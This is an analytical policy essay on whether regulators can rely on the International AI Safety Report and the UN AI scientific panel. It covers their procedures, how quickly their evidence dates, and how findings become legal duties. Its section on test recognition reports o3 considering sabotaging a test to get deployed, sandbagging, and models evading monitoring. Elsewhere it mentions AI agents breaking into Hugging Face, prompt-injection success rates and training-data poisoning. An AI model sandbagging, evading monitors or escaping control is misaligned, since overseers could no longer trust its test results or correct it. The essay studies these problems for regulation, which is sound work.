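When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Iran's representative said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's membership does fairly well by that standard. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, while only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had nominees for the 2026 edition of the Report. None of that edition's writers lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though its senior advisers include professors at universities in Brazil and Chile.

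Oweke writes that, besides membership, developing countries' negotiators sought a greater role in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to give the UN panel administrative and governance guidance. Governments in the Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's independence from governments makes it more credible to European officials, but it also gives developing countries less influence than they asked for. Oweke negotiated for one side and so has a stake in this account.

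The panel's funding adds to the imbalance. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that the panel warns about the concentration of AI power in rich countries while relying on money from three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They suggest pooling contributions so that no government's donation pays for a particular output.

### Pressure towards weak wording

A text that many people have to accept may end up vague. Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of presenting a "smoothed" consensus when its mandate was to document both agreement and disagreement. They want it to set out competing scientific views and use consistent terms for how certain each finding is, much as the IPCC does. This would help regulators, who need to know whether a sentence is cautious because the evidence is weak or because people who read strong evidence differently compromised.

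The Report faces less of this pressure because the Chair does not need the nominees' agreement, but for the same reason a regulator can claim less for it. Bommasani, who helped to write the 2026 edition, distinguishes between synthesising evidence and forming a scientific consensus. He calls the Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but argues that its role is to identify existing agreement, and that AI research has no proper mechanism for forming new agreement. He wrote this before the UN panel began its work. If he is right, a regulator should cite a finding as the scientific consensus only where the Report explicitly says that experts agree.

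The September brief shows that the UN panel can publish strong language. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes its conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It added that although the attack on Hugging Face was eventually stopped, this was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. Such language is stronger than saying that methods "remain underdeveloped".

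At an event in New York the same day, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Ressa criticised treating AI risk as either existential or unimportant, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. These remarks don't contradict the brief, which covered a documented incident, but they suggest that members with different backgrounds agree more easily about what happened than about what it implies for the future.

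The panel's clearest statement on control is in a thematic brief, and Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. This remains a difficulty for a regulator who wants to use the stronger wording.

### Whether the procedures earn acceptance

The existing procedures are good enough for putting a risk on the agenda. Governments chose many of the people involved, but no critic mentioned here has shown that a government or company dictated a finding. The procedures are probably also good enough for justifying a law, if ministers cite the reports as expert judgement and not as something their government has agreed to.

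Using either text to interpret an open legal term against a company is harder to defend, because the company had at most a chance to comment on the Report and cannot see how the UN panel settled a disputed sentence or what interests its members declared. The company can fairly ask how the experts reached a finding that is used against it.

One remedy would be to give governments a vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's submission on the panel's design, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed an Advisory Council that could amend the text and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissenting opinions. Unlike a unanimity rule, this would stop one hostile government from blocking publication. It would also give the text more political weight. However, a large enough majority could remove an accurate but unwelcome finding, which would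 then survive only if the notes of dissent recorded it.

Publishing more about the process would be easier and less risky. Both bodies could release reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, and the UN panel could state what share of its members must support a finding. These steps would do little for governments that want more influence over the text, but they would answer many of the objections from companies and researchers. Oweke thinks the decisions the UN panel makes before its first annual report will determine whether it can anchor global AI governance. On that view, the panel has until May 2027 to adopt rules for publishing this information.

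## Whether the findings are sound and current enough to rely on

The second premise is that the findings are sound. Even a fair process can produce a finding that is wrong or out of date. Soundness matters most when a regulator uses a report against a company, because the company's lawyers will look for newer evidence. Both international reports acknowledge that evidence lags behind the technology, but the lag varies a lot between subjects.

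### The evidence dilemma and an objection to it

Bengio and colleagues' account of the evidence dilemma includes the risk of acting early as well as the risk of waiting, while the United Nations panel's account leans towards action. The panel says that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It admits that acting now means acting with too little scientific grounding, but when it describes the dilemma, it doesn't mention any harm that a premature rule could do.

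One objection is that the dilemma can justify acting on almost any evidence. If strong evidence is a reason to act, and weak evidence is a reason to act before it is too late, no finding counts against acting. The same reasoning would support nearly any rule on nearly any new technology.

This objection holds for the dilemma alone, which describes a problem without favouring a particular rule. A government also has to judge how bad the harm would be, whether it could reverse the rule later, and how soon better evidence is likely to arrive. These questions are easier to skip when the dilemma is presented as one-sided than when both sides are given. It also helps to ask anyone who invokes the dilemma what result would change their mind, because someone who can't name one is not really relying on evidence.

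The dilemma also helps to explain why the February 2026 edition has a narrower scope, concentrating on subjects "where scientific understanding is thinnest". This focus is sensible for helping ministers with hard decisions but awkward for regulators, who get the most detail on the subjects where the findings are least certain.

### What the evidence consists of

Both reports draw on peer-reviewed papers, preprints, company documents, expert forecasts, and data from research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. The quality of this evidence differs by risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, robust empirical evidence now exists on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical arguments.

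Much of the basic information comes from AI companies. The 2026 edition marks some sources with asterisks, which the interim edition used for work with close ties to AI companies. It gives an asterisked source for 11 of the 12 language systems it names as examples. Relying on companies is hard to avoid, because often only the developer can describe a model in detail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most of the leading models, especially those used only internally. The United Nations panel adds that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

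The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* charts how often attackers get past a model's safeguards with specially written inputs, a technique called prompt injection. Attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time, and the rate had been falling slightly. The developers reported these rates, so a regulator who cited the improvement would be relying on the companies that benefit from it.

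The UN panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model cites Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These fixes are somewhat better evidence than a test score, because the flaws were in software that people use.

Independent tests can also mislead, by making a model look more or less capable than it is. If a model has seen the questions during training, its score will be too high. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may do worse than it could. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. A regulator therefore can't correct for these problems by assuming that every result errs in the same direction.

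#### How the Report expresses uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues mostly express uncertainty in ordinary words. They list what most experts agree AI can and cannot do, say where experts disagree, and describe gaps in the evidence. They occasionally give probabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records.

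Elsewhere, a phrase such as "remains uncertain" has no fixed meaning, so a reader can't tell whether it means that a harm has a 5% or a 40% chance of happening. The IPCC, by contrast, ties its terms to likelihood scales.

A common scale would be hard to apply at present. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Most work on catastrophic risks is still qualitative, and there are few methods for estimating the probability of scenarios. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors can split an accident into smaller failures, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. To do this, they have to know in advance how a reactor can fail, and nobody has a list of possible failures for AI systems that perform almost any task in almost any setting. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote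 the paper, also led a chapter of the Report, so at least one of the Report's writers knows about this limitation.

### How long a task AI can complete

Both international reports rely on the same series of measurements for the length of tasks that AI can complete, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty, and the AI system usually finishes much faster.

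Bengio and colleagues write that the most capable systems "achieve only 50% success on tasks lasting just over two hours". For 80% success, they give 25 minutes in the section on current capabilities and 30 minutes in the section on capabilities by 2030. The two-hour figure matches METR's original estimate for GPT-5. METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks in January, a few days before the Report came out. The table gives METR's 50% horizons in minutes, with uncertainty ranges in parentheses.

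| Model | Added to METR's tracker | Original tasks | Revised tasks, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | No estimate in January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The Report's figure was slightly out of date at its own cut-off, since METR had added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, but the two models' ranges overlap so much that this hardly matters. By publication the gap was larger, because METR's highest estimate in January was 320 minutes, well over twice the Report's figure.

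Some of that gap comes from METR revising its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's on the original tasks and one and a half times GPT-5's on the revised ones.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had apparently reached the limit of what METR could measure. If the new model's horizon was near 16 hours, the Report's 50% figure was too low by a factor of about seven a little over five months after the Report's cut-off. METR had also corrected a calculation error in March, so the January figures are not final either.

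The 80% figure is harder to check, because METR's January table contains only 50% horizons. METR finds very similar trends at both levels, so the Report's half hour is probably out of date as well. But comparing that half hour with the table's 320 minutes, which is a 50% horizon, would misleadingly show a tenfold increase, when the like-for-like increase was a little over twofold.

#### What the longer horizons mean

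Bengio and colleagues also conclude that the reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible". The newer figures don't refute this, since a system that fails half the time is not reliable. METR warns against reading too much into its results. Its tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a computer can check. Performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole.

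The human times are also uncertain. They reflect how long a task takes someone new to a project, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. Its time horizon is therefore least reliable at the task lengths the newest models have reached.

#### The rate of progress

Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. If this continued, they write, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with 80% success. At 50% success, METR found almost the same rate since 2019, with a doubling time of 196 days. The doubling time has been shorter recently, at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

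In July 2026 the United Nations panel gave a range of "four to seven months". This covers METR's long-run figure and its figure since 2023, but not its fastest estimate, 89 days (about three months). Leaving that estimate out is defensible, because METR gives no uncertainty range for it and warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The choice of rate matters a lot for planning. Going from half-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes four doublings, which would take 28 months at the Report's rate, about 17 months at METR's rate since 2023, and a year at METR's rate since 2024. A law that takes two years to pass could therefore be in place before AI systems can complete eight-hour tasks, or well after.

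Forecasts in the Report can go out of date just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. Five months later the UN panel reported a top score of 88% on the test's first three tiers. The forecasts and the score may not cover the same problems, but AI seems to have passed the level experts expected for 2030 in the same year the Report was published.

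### Help with biological weapons

On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" in making such weapons. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* identifies them as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says that they relied on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hinder people trying to make such weapons.

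A randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, too late for the Report, tested part of this directly. The researchers gave some of 153 novices access to AI models from mid-2025 and others only the internet. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, about four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence.

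This result is evidence against the claim that a chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent laboratory worker, since about 95% of the people who had AI still failed. The models were from roughly the same generation as those that had led developers to add safeguards, so the trial bears directly on the developers' concern. It suggests that written instructions, however good, do not remove the need for practical skill.

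But the trial had too few successes in either group to show whether AI gives a smaller advantage. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. A six-point advantage would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate. Completion is also a demanding measure, since AI could help people get further without helping them finish.

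The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might get more out of the same advice, and none about how much newer models would help. Laboratory work is also only one stage in making a weapon. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which link the probability of each stage to success in the stages before it. In such a model, this trial would lower the estimate for one stage and leave the others unchanged.

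The trial does not contradict the Report, which describes what developers could not rule out and does not claim that AI has helped novices make weapons. But almost no experiment could contradict a statement about what developers could not rule out, because, as the same edition notes, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that an AI system cannot perform a dangerous task. The statement can support a modest precaution, such as closer monitoring of requests about pathogens, but it is weak evidence that the risk is large.

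The United Nations panel said in July that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make bioengineered agents, which is a stronger claim than the Report makes. The claim is hard to reconcile with the trial's results, at least for practical work by novices, so a regulator who quotes it should also mention the trial.

This case is also a fair test of the objection to the evidence dilemma. Someone who wants strict rules can reasonably reply that the models in the trial are now old. But if they gave that reply to every null result, no trial could ever count against the rules. The best remedy is to repeat the trial with current models and more participants, after agreeing on what size of effect would justify stricter or looser rules.

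### Findings that date and findings that last

Measurements of what AI can do go out of date fastest. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. According to the United Nations panel, the best models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of cases, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier. Statements that AI cannot do something are just as likely to go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that most experts thought AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days, and a regulator should check whether this is still true before relying on it.

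The panel repeats an earlier finding that AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It adds that such results are "a floor, not a ceiling", because capabilities have improved since. A regulator can treat most capability figures in either report the same way, as evidence that AI can do at least this much in a test. The figures don't show how well the results carry over to real work.

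Findings about how the technology and the industry work stay true for longer. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once they have released it. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world performance. Companies know more about their models than governments do, although a disclosure law could change that. These findings were true in 2024 and will probably still be true in 2027.

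Some findings about safeguards will date sooner than others. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* gives a success rate for prompt injection attacks, but that rate applies to a particular set of models and will change with the next ones. The update also cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model, whatever its size, misbehave in response to specific prompts. That result is about how models learn, so it should remain relevant for longer, unless developers find a good defence.

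An old finding can also be useful for judging past conduct. If a regulator wants to know what a company should have known in January 2026, evidence from late 2025 is more relevant than a measurement from May 2026.

### Replies to the problem of delay

The UN panel estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows three- to eightfold in a year. An annual report will therefore contain badly outdated figures by the time the next one appears, even if everything in it was correct when published.

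Key updates reduce the delay, but they cover only selected subjects. The second, on safeguards and risk management, did not revise the figures on capabilities. An update also takes time to write and review, and capability estimates can change considerably in that time. METR's highest estimate on its original tasks rose from 173 to 289 minutes between its November and December additions. Updates suit subjects where a few months make little difference, such as new company policies or kinds of safeguard.

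The UN panel's thematic briefs can respond to events. Its brief on the loss of control over AI agents came out about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which is quick for an international body. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. If news events determine their subjects, the panel may also neglect risks that develop slowly or have not yet caused a public incident.

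A standing group of experts could answer a regulator's questions as they come up, such as whether a finding from February still holds. The UN panel is a standing body and says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and the EU has its own scientific panel. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in risk modelling depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update models over time, which an annual report can't do. But a quick answer from a few experts is easier to challenge than a text that more than 100 people have worked on or reviewed, so the group would have to publish its reasons and sources with each answer.

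For numbers that change every few weeks, the reports may do better to explain what a measurement means and refer readers to a dated public source for the latest value. METR's tracker is one such source, but it has gaps. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it can't cover every model. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Both international reports rely on METR, so an error in its work would affect both, and their agreement on task length is not independent confirmation. Governments could reduce this dependence by paying a second group to measure the same thing with different tasks.

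### Whether the reports understate or overstate risk

A consensus report is likely to understate risk because its writers tend to drop claims that some of their colleagues reject, and they can't include evidence that appears after the cut-off. Ressa has said that the UN panel's text was the minimum its members could all support. The February edition of the Report lagged well behind what AI could do on task length and mathematics.

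The Report may also overstate the risks, because it focuses on them, gives weight to companies' statements about what they could not rule out, and has a Chair known for his concern about advanced AI. Ireland's nominee complained in 2024 that the tone was too negative. The best direct evidence so far on biological weapons is less alarming than a reader of the Report might expect.

The Report includes a good deal of evidence that makes AI look less powerful or less harmful. It finds no effect on overall employment so far, although there are signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations. It also says that AI use for manipulation is not yet widespread, and that test results often exaggerate how useful a system is in practice. Writers who wanted to maximise alarm would probably have left much of this out. Bengio was more forceful in his interview with Transformer, saying that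 several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". A regulator should cite the Report's wording rather than the interview, because only the Report was reviewed.

Both claims are partly right, because they apply to different steps in the argument. The reports tend to understate what AI can do, since capabilities improve after the reports' cut-off dates. They may overstate how easily a capability leads to harm, since there are few direct tests of that step and the writers often have to infer the danger from test scores. A regulator using an old capability figure should therefore raise the estimate of what AI can do, but should not raise the estimate of harm by the same proportion.

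Loss of control is the hardest case to judge. In February, the Report said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and people eventually stopped the attack, so the break-in does not clearly contradict the February statement. Under the UN panel's broader definition, which requires only a lack of reliable control, the statement looks much too reassuring. Before relying on either text, a regulator has to check which definition it uses.

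## What regulators need from the reports and how they have used them

A company cannot comply with or violate a scientific finding, even a sound and current one such as "Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them." The third premise, translation, is that regulators can turn such findings into duties. They can, but only by making several decisions that the scientists leave open. There is also little evidence so far that the Report has changed the wording of a rule.

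### What a rule needs besides a finding

A binding rule has at least seven parts. The table sets them beside what Bengio and colleagues supply in the 2026 edition.

| Part of a rule | What the regulator has to decide | What the 2026 edition offers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which companies and models fall under the rule | A scientific definition of general-purpose AI |
| Threshold | When the duty starts | Existing thresholds and some of their weaknesses |
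| Test method | How to tell whether a model has reached the threshold | A survey of tests and of the ways they fail |
| Duty | What the company must do, and by when | Lists of practices, with examples of companies that use them |
| Acceptable risk | How much risk may remain | A description of how companies set their own limits |
| Costs | What burden is proportionate, and who bears it | General remarks on competition and trade-offs |
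| Legal authority | Which law lets the regulator impose the duty | A summary of some existing laws |

Regulators also have to translate some of the reports' terms into legal ones. In EU law, companies owe the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harms from the most capable models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, such as job losses, and they note that the AI Act uses the term differently. An official who cited their chapter on systemic risks to support a duty to test for hacking ability would be citing evidence about jobs and human autonomy.

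Some current rules apply once a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may stop working well, because developers can now improve results by using more computing power each time a model answers a question. Companies' own thresholds offer no obvious replacement, because each is defined differently: OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, xAI relies on scores in public benchmarks, and NVIDIA scores models from one to five. A regulator who wants one threshold for all companies has to choose it, and the Report doesn't rank the options.

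Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision about whether a model's risk is acceptable before the model is released. Some companies look at marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is informative, but if every company compares its model with a competitor's latest release, the total risk can grow substantially through increases that each look small. Regulators have to decide whether to allow the comparison and, if so, against which baseline.

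Costs and legal authority depend on where the rule will apply. A company that delays a release for extra tests can lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a regulator has to judge how much that matters in its own market. The EU's code of practice deals with cost partly by letting small companies give less detail in their reports to the AI Office. Each commitment in the code begins with the articles of the AI Act that it implements.

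### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In one of their examples, evaluators gave OpenAI's o3 questions about a dangerous capability and told it that a high score could lead to the removal of that capability. The model's chain of thought, the text it produces before answering, included the possibility that this was a test and the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" In other experiments, models scored lower than usual, which evaluators call sandbagging, when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

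These laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and research into the causes is at an early stage, but they still matter to anyone writing a law.

Suppose a legislature requires developers to test each advanced model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and forbids release if the model completes more than 35% of the tasks. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks it or that the model recognised the test and underperformed. The errors this problem causes therefore all allow the release of models that the legislature meant to stop.

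In a hypothetical case, a company tests a model 1,000 times and it succeeds in 34% of the runs, just under the limit. An outside evaluator then reads the chains of thought. In 300 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it succeeded in 20% of those. It succeeded in 40% of the other 700, which is over the limit. The company could reply that tasks which look artificial may also be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that recognising the test lowered the score. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare results on more and less realistic versions of the same tasks. Even then, a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

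If the legislature limited how often a model may mention being tested, the limit would probably backfire. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers penalise such behaviour, models can produce outputs that evade monitoring. A company could meet the limit by training its model to stop mentioning tests, and evaluators would then lose one of the few signs that a model has detected a test.

The EU's code, which dates from July 2025, contains a more sensible approach. Signatories have to:

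- use techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests, which includes a model detecting the test and underperforming
- give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- allow a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities
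- keep gathering information after release, partly by giving independent evaluators free access

The drafters already knew about the problem when they wrote these provisions, half a year before the 2026 edition came out. The edition could still help officials enforce the provisions, because a company will find it harder to treat the problem as negligible if recognition has become more common. But in the same passage, Bengio and colleagues add that early attempts to design better tests have reduced this behaviour without eliminating it, so a company can argue that no available method would have given a reliable answer.

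#### What the legislature still has to choose

More research on test recognition would settle few of the remaining choices. The hardest is what to do when nobody can rule out that a model recognised the test. A legislature could forbid release until the developer proves that the model did not, but no current method provides that proof, so the rule might keep every advanced model off the market. It could instead accept the score as it stands, but the law would then add little. A middle course is staged release, in which a few vetted customers get access first and the developer watches how the model behaves in real use. People who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and so prefer different options.

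The legislature also has to specify which version of a model needs testing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that had been given a warmer, more caring tone. Their error rates rose by between 10 and 30 percentage points, and some of the errors were unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models did. Repeating the same benchmarks after every adjustment would be expensive and would miss changes like this one. Monitoring after release might catch them, but a regulator whose legal powers cover only tests before release may not be able to require it.

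Evaluations also take time, and the EU's code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most of them. A large developer can plan for that, but a small one may run short of money. Whether to exempt small developers depends partly on how dangerous their models could be and on how much the legislature values competition.

### The case for and against policy neutrality

Both international reports deliberately leave such choices to governments, partly because governments that disagree about regulation can support the same account of the evidence as long as it doesn't commit them to anything. When Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent the January 2025 edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee, he could welcome it without promising new rules. His letter opened with the government's plan to use AI for growth and later noted that the report makes no policy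 recommendations (Kyle, 2025). Neutrality doesn't always secure governments' support, however, as the United States showed when it refused to back the 2026 edition.

Defenders of neutrality also argue that ministers should make the decision. AI researchers know more than ministers about how often models recognise that they are being tested, but they have no special knowledge of how much delay to a useful product is worth a given reduction in risk. Voters can remove a minister who misjudges that trade-off, but they can't remove the Chair of the Report.

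*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., is an influential account of the roles that experts can play. It defines a "science arbiter" as an expert who answers factual questions from decision-makers, an "issue advocate" as one who argues for a particular policy, and an "honest broker" as one who sets out a range of options so that others can choose. Pielke also warns against stealth advocacy, in which experts promote a policy while claiming only to present the science. The Report mostly fits the science arbiter role. Its chapter on risk management, which covers practices from bug bounties to safety cases, comes closer to that of the honest broker. But the chapter's tables explain only what each practice is and who uses it, not what a government would gain or lose by requiring it.

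Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, raised a more basic objection to the idea of neutral advice in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators. She argued that advisers can't cleanly separate science from policy, and that the line between them is itself negotiated. On this view, the choice of what to include in an assessment and how to describe it can shape policy even if the assessment makes no recommendations.

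The 2026 edition's narrower scope is one example, since it gives officials far more to cite on biological weapons than on biased decisions. A smaller example is the table in which Bengio and colleagues list nine ways to reduce risk. Only the entry on "red lines or prohibitions" lists any limitations (prohibitions are hard to agree on and enforce). The entry on if-then commitments, which companies write for themselves, lists none. The chapter discusses doubts about companies' commitments at some length elsewhere, so the difference is probably an accident of editing. But an official who read only the table could conclude that prohibitions are the only option with known problems.

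Jasanoff's objection applies well to the Report, but adding recommendations could still do harm. Writers can correct a slanted table when reviewers point it out, whereas a recommendation to ban something would give governments that oppose the ban a reason to leave. In practice, a regulator shouldn't treat the Report's emphasis as a ranking of which risks deserve rules.

Critics have a better case when they complain that neutrality deprives regulators of comparisons. A ministry choosing between mandatory tests, liability for harm and public disclosure can read about all three in the Report, but it still has to work out which would prevent the most harm for the money. The Report could state what each option would probably achieve for a given aim without recommending one. Similarly, the IPCC's working group on mitigation assesses the costs and effects of different ways to cut emissions and leaves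 the choice to governments.

They would struggle to do much of this today. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management remains limited, and that laws such as California's SB 53 are too recent to assess their effects in detail. The UN panel found a similar gap. Where there is enough evidence, Bengio's team already makes comparisons, concluding for example that several layers of safeguards protect better than one. A lack of data therefore explains the missing comparisons better than neutrality does, and governments could help by measuring what their new rules achieve. The critics would be right if good data became available and the writers still declined to compare policies.

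### The EU code of practice

The clearest documented use of the Report in rule-making is in a draft of the EU's code. Its drafters had to decide which large-scale risks every signatory must assess. The European Commission listed a taxonomy of such risks among the main features of the first draft. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) explains how the drafters chose the risks. They considered, among other things, whether a risk was "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks and guidance", and gave four examples: the Report's interim edition, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and papers by the UN's advisory body and the OECD.

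This is the second of the four kinds of use, evidence for a rule's justification. It probably made little difference to the list, because any of the other three documents could have served the same purpose, and Oliver and colleagues also considered the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, how quickly the harm could occur, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a developer could assess it.

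Being covered in the Report didn't guarantee a risk a place on the list either. The interim edition discussed both bias and AI's effects on the environment. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of its five main risks, but put risks to the environment among the additional ones that companies only had to consider. In the final version, the drafters left discrimination off the main list too.

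The final version also has no list of international documents. When the drafters set out the four risks that every signatory of the EU's code has to examine, they refer only to "international approaches". The provisions on identifying, analysing and accepting risks and on testing models do not mention the Report. One plausible reason is that the drafters were simplifying the text. They explained in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying it, and a list of examples is easy to cut. The interim edition had also been superseded by then.

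In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues hoped to keep the code current by referring companies to "dynamic sources of information", such as incident databases, risk registers, technical standards and guidance from the AI Office. The Report isn't among their examples, although its Chair was one of the drafters. A database that changes every week, or guidance from the authority that will judge the company, is more useful for keeping the code current than a summary that appears about once a year.

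The Report may have influenced the code more through people than through citations. Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards while also chairing the Report. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the same group, advised him on planning the 2026 edition. Rishi Bommasani and Marietje Schaake also worked on both documents. All four would probably have brought much the same views to the code without the Report, so it is hard to tell how much the Report shaped the final text.

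Regulators should also avoid the circular argument that this overlap makes possible. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues present the code as part of a trend towards more standardised risk management. An official who cited that passage as independent support for the code would partly be citing people who wrote it.

The EU code's drafters had to add much that no scientific assessment contains. The Report describes the evidence dilemma but recommends neither acting nor waiting. The code's signatories recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where the data don't yet permit a complete assessment, which favours acting. CSET considers that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", so the drafters can't simply have copied the practices the Report surveys.

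Companies can still use the Report in their own compliance work. They have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and they may base this estimate on aggregate forecasts and surveys. The 2026 edition contains forecasts that could help, but companies are free to use others, so the code gives the Report no special standing here.

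### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law before the 2026 edition came out, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as setting transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Report's mention of the law isn't evidence that the Report influenced California.

The law's central idea probably doesn't depend on the Report. Several developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months before the first full edition. Legislators could have based a disclosure law on what companies were already doing. California also had its own expert assessment, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025. Bommasani was one of its lead writers, so shared authorship again makes influence hard to trace.

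Similar wording in the Report and in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would be weak evidence that the Report influenced either law, because legislators, companies and scientists all draw on the same frameworks and research. A citation in a bill's findings or a committee's analysis would be better evidence, and would count as using the Report to justify a law. Copying a definition from the Report into a law would be a stronger use, because the scientists' wording would help determine which companies had to comply. A duty to act on each new edition would be the strongest use, but it would be politically awkward in the United States because the federal government refused to back the 2026 edition.

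### Government papers in the UK, India and Australia

In their documents, these three governments use the Report to draw attention to AI risk, the least demanding of the four uses. In his letter of 29 January 2025, Kyle called it "an important resource for policymakers worldwide" and promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. The Report prompted the letter, but Kyle proposed no measure based on its findings. He also wrote of significant progress towards "an international consensus on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI". That description is generous, because the Chair can publish the Report without the nominees' agreement.

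India's documented reference to the Report is the foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, in the edition by Bengio and colleagues. He writes that global frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence, and that governments must deal with these gaps alongside innovation. The foreword states a minister's priorities clearly, but it is weaker evidence of use than a reference in an Indian policy paper, because its purpose is to introduce the Report and it binds nobody.

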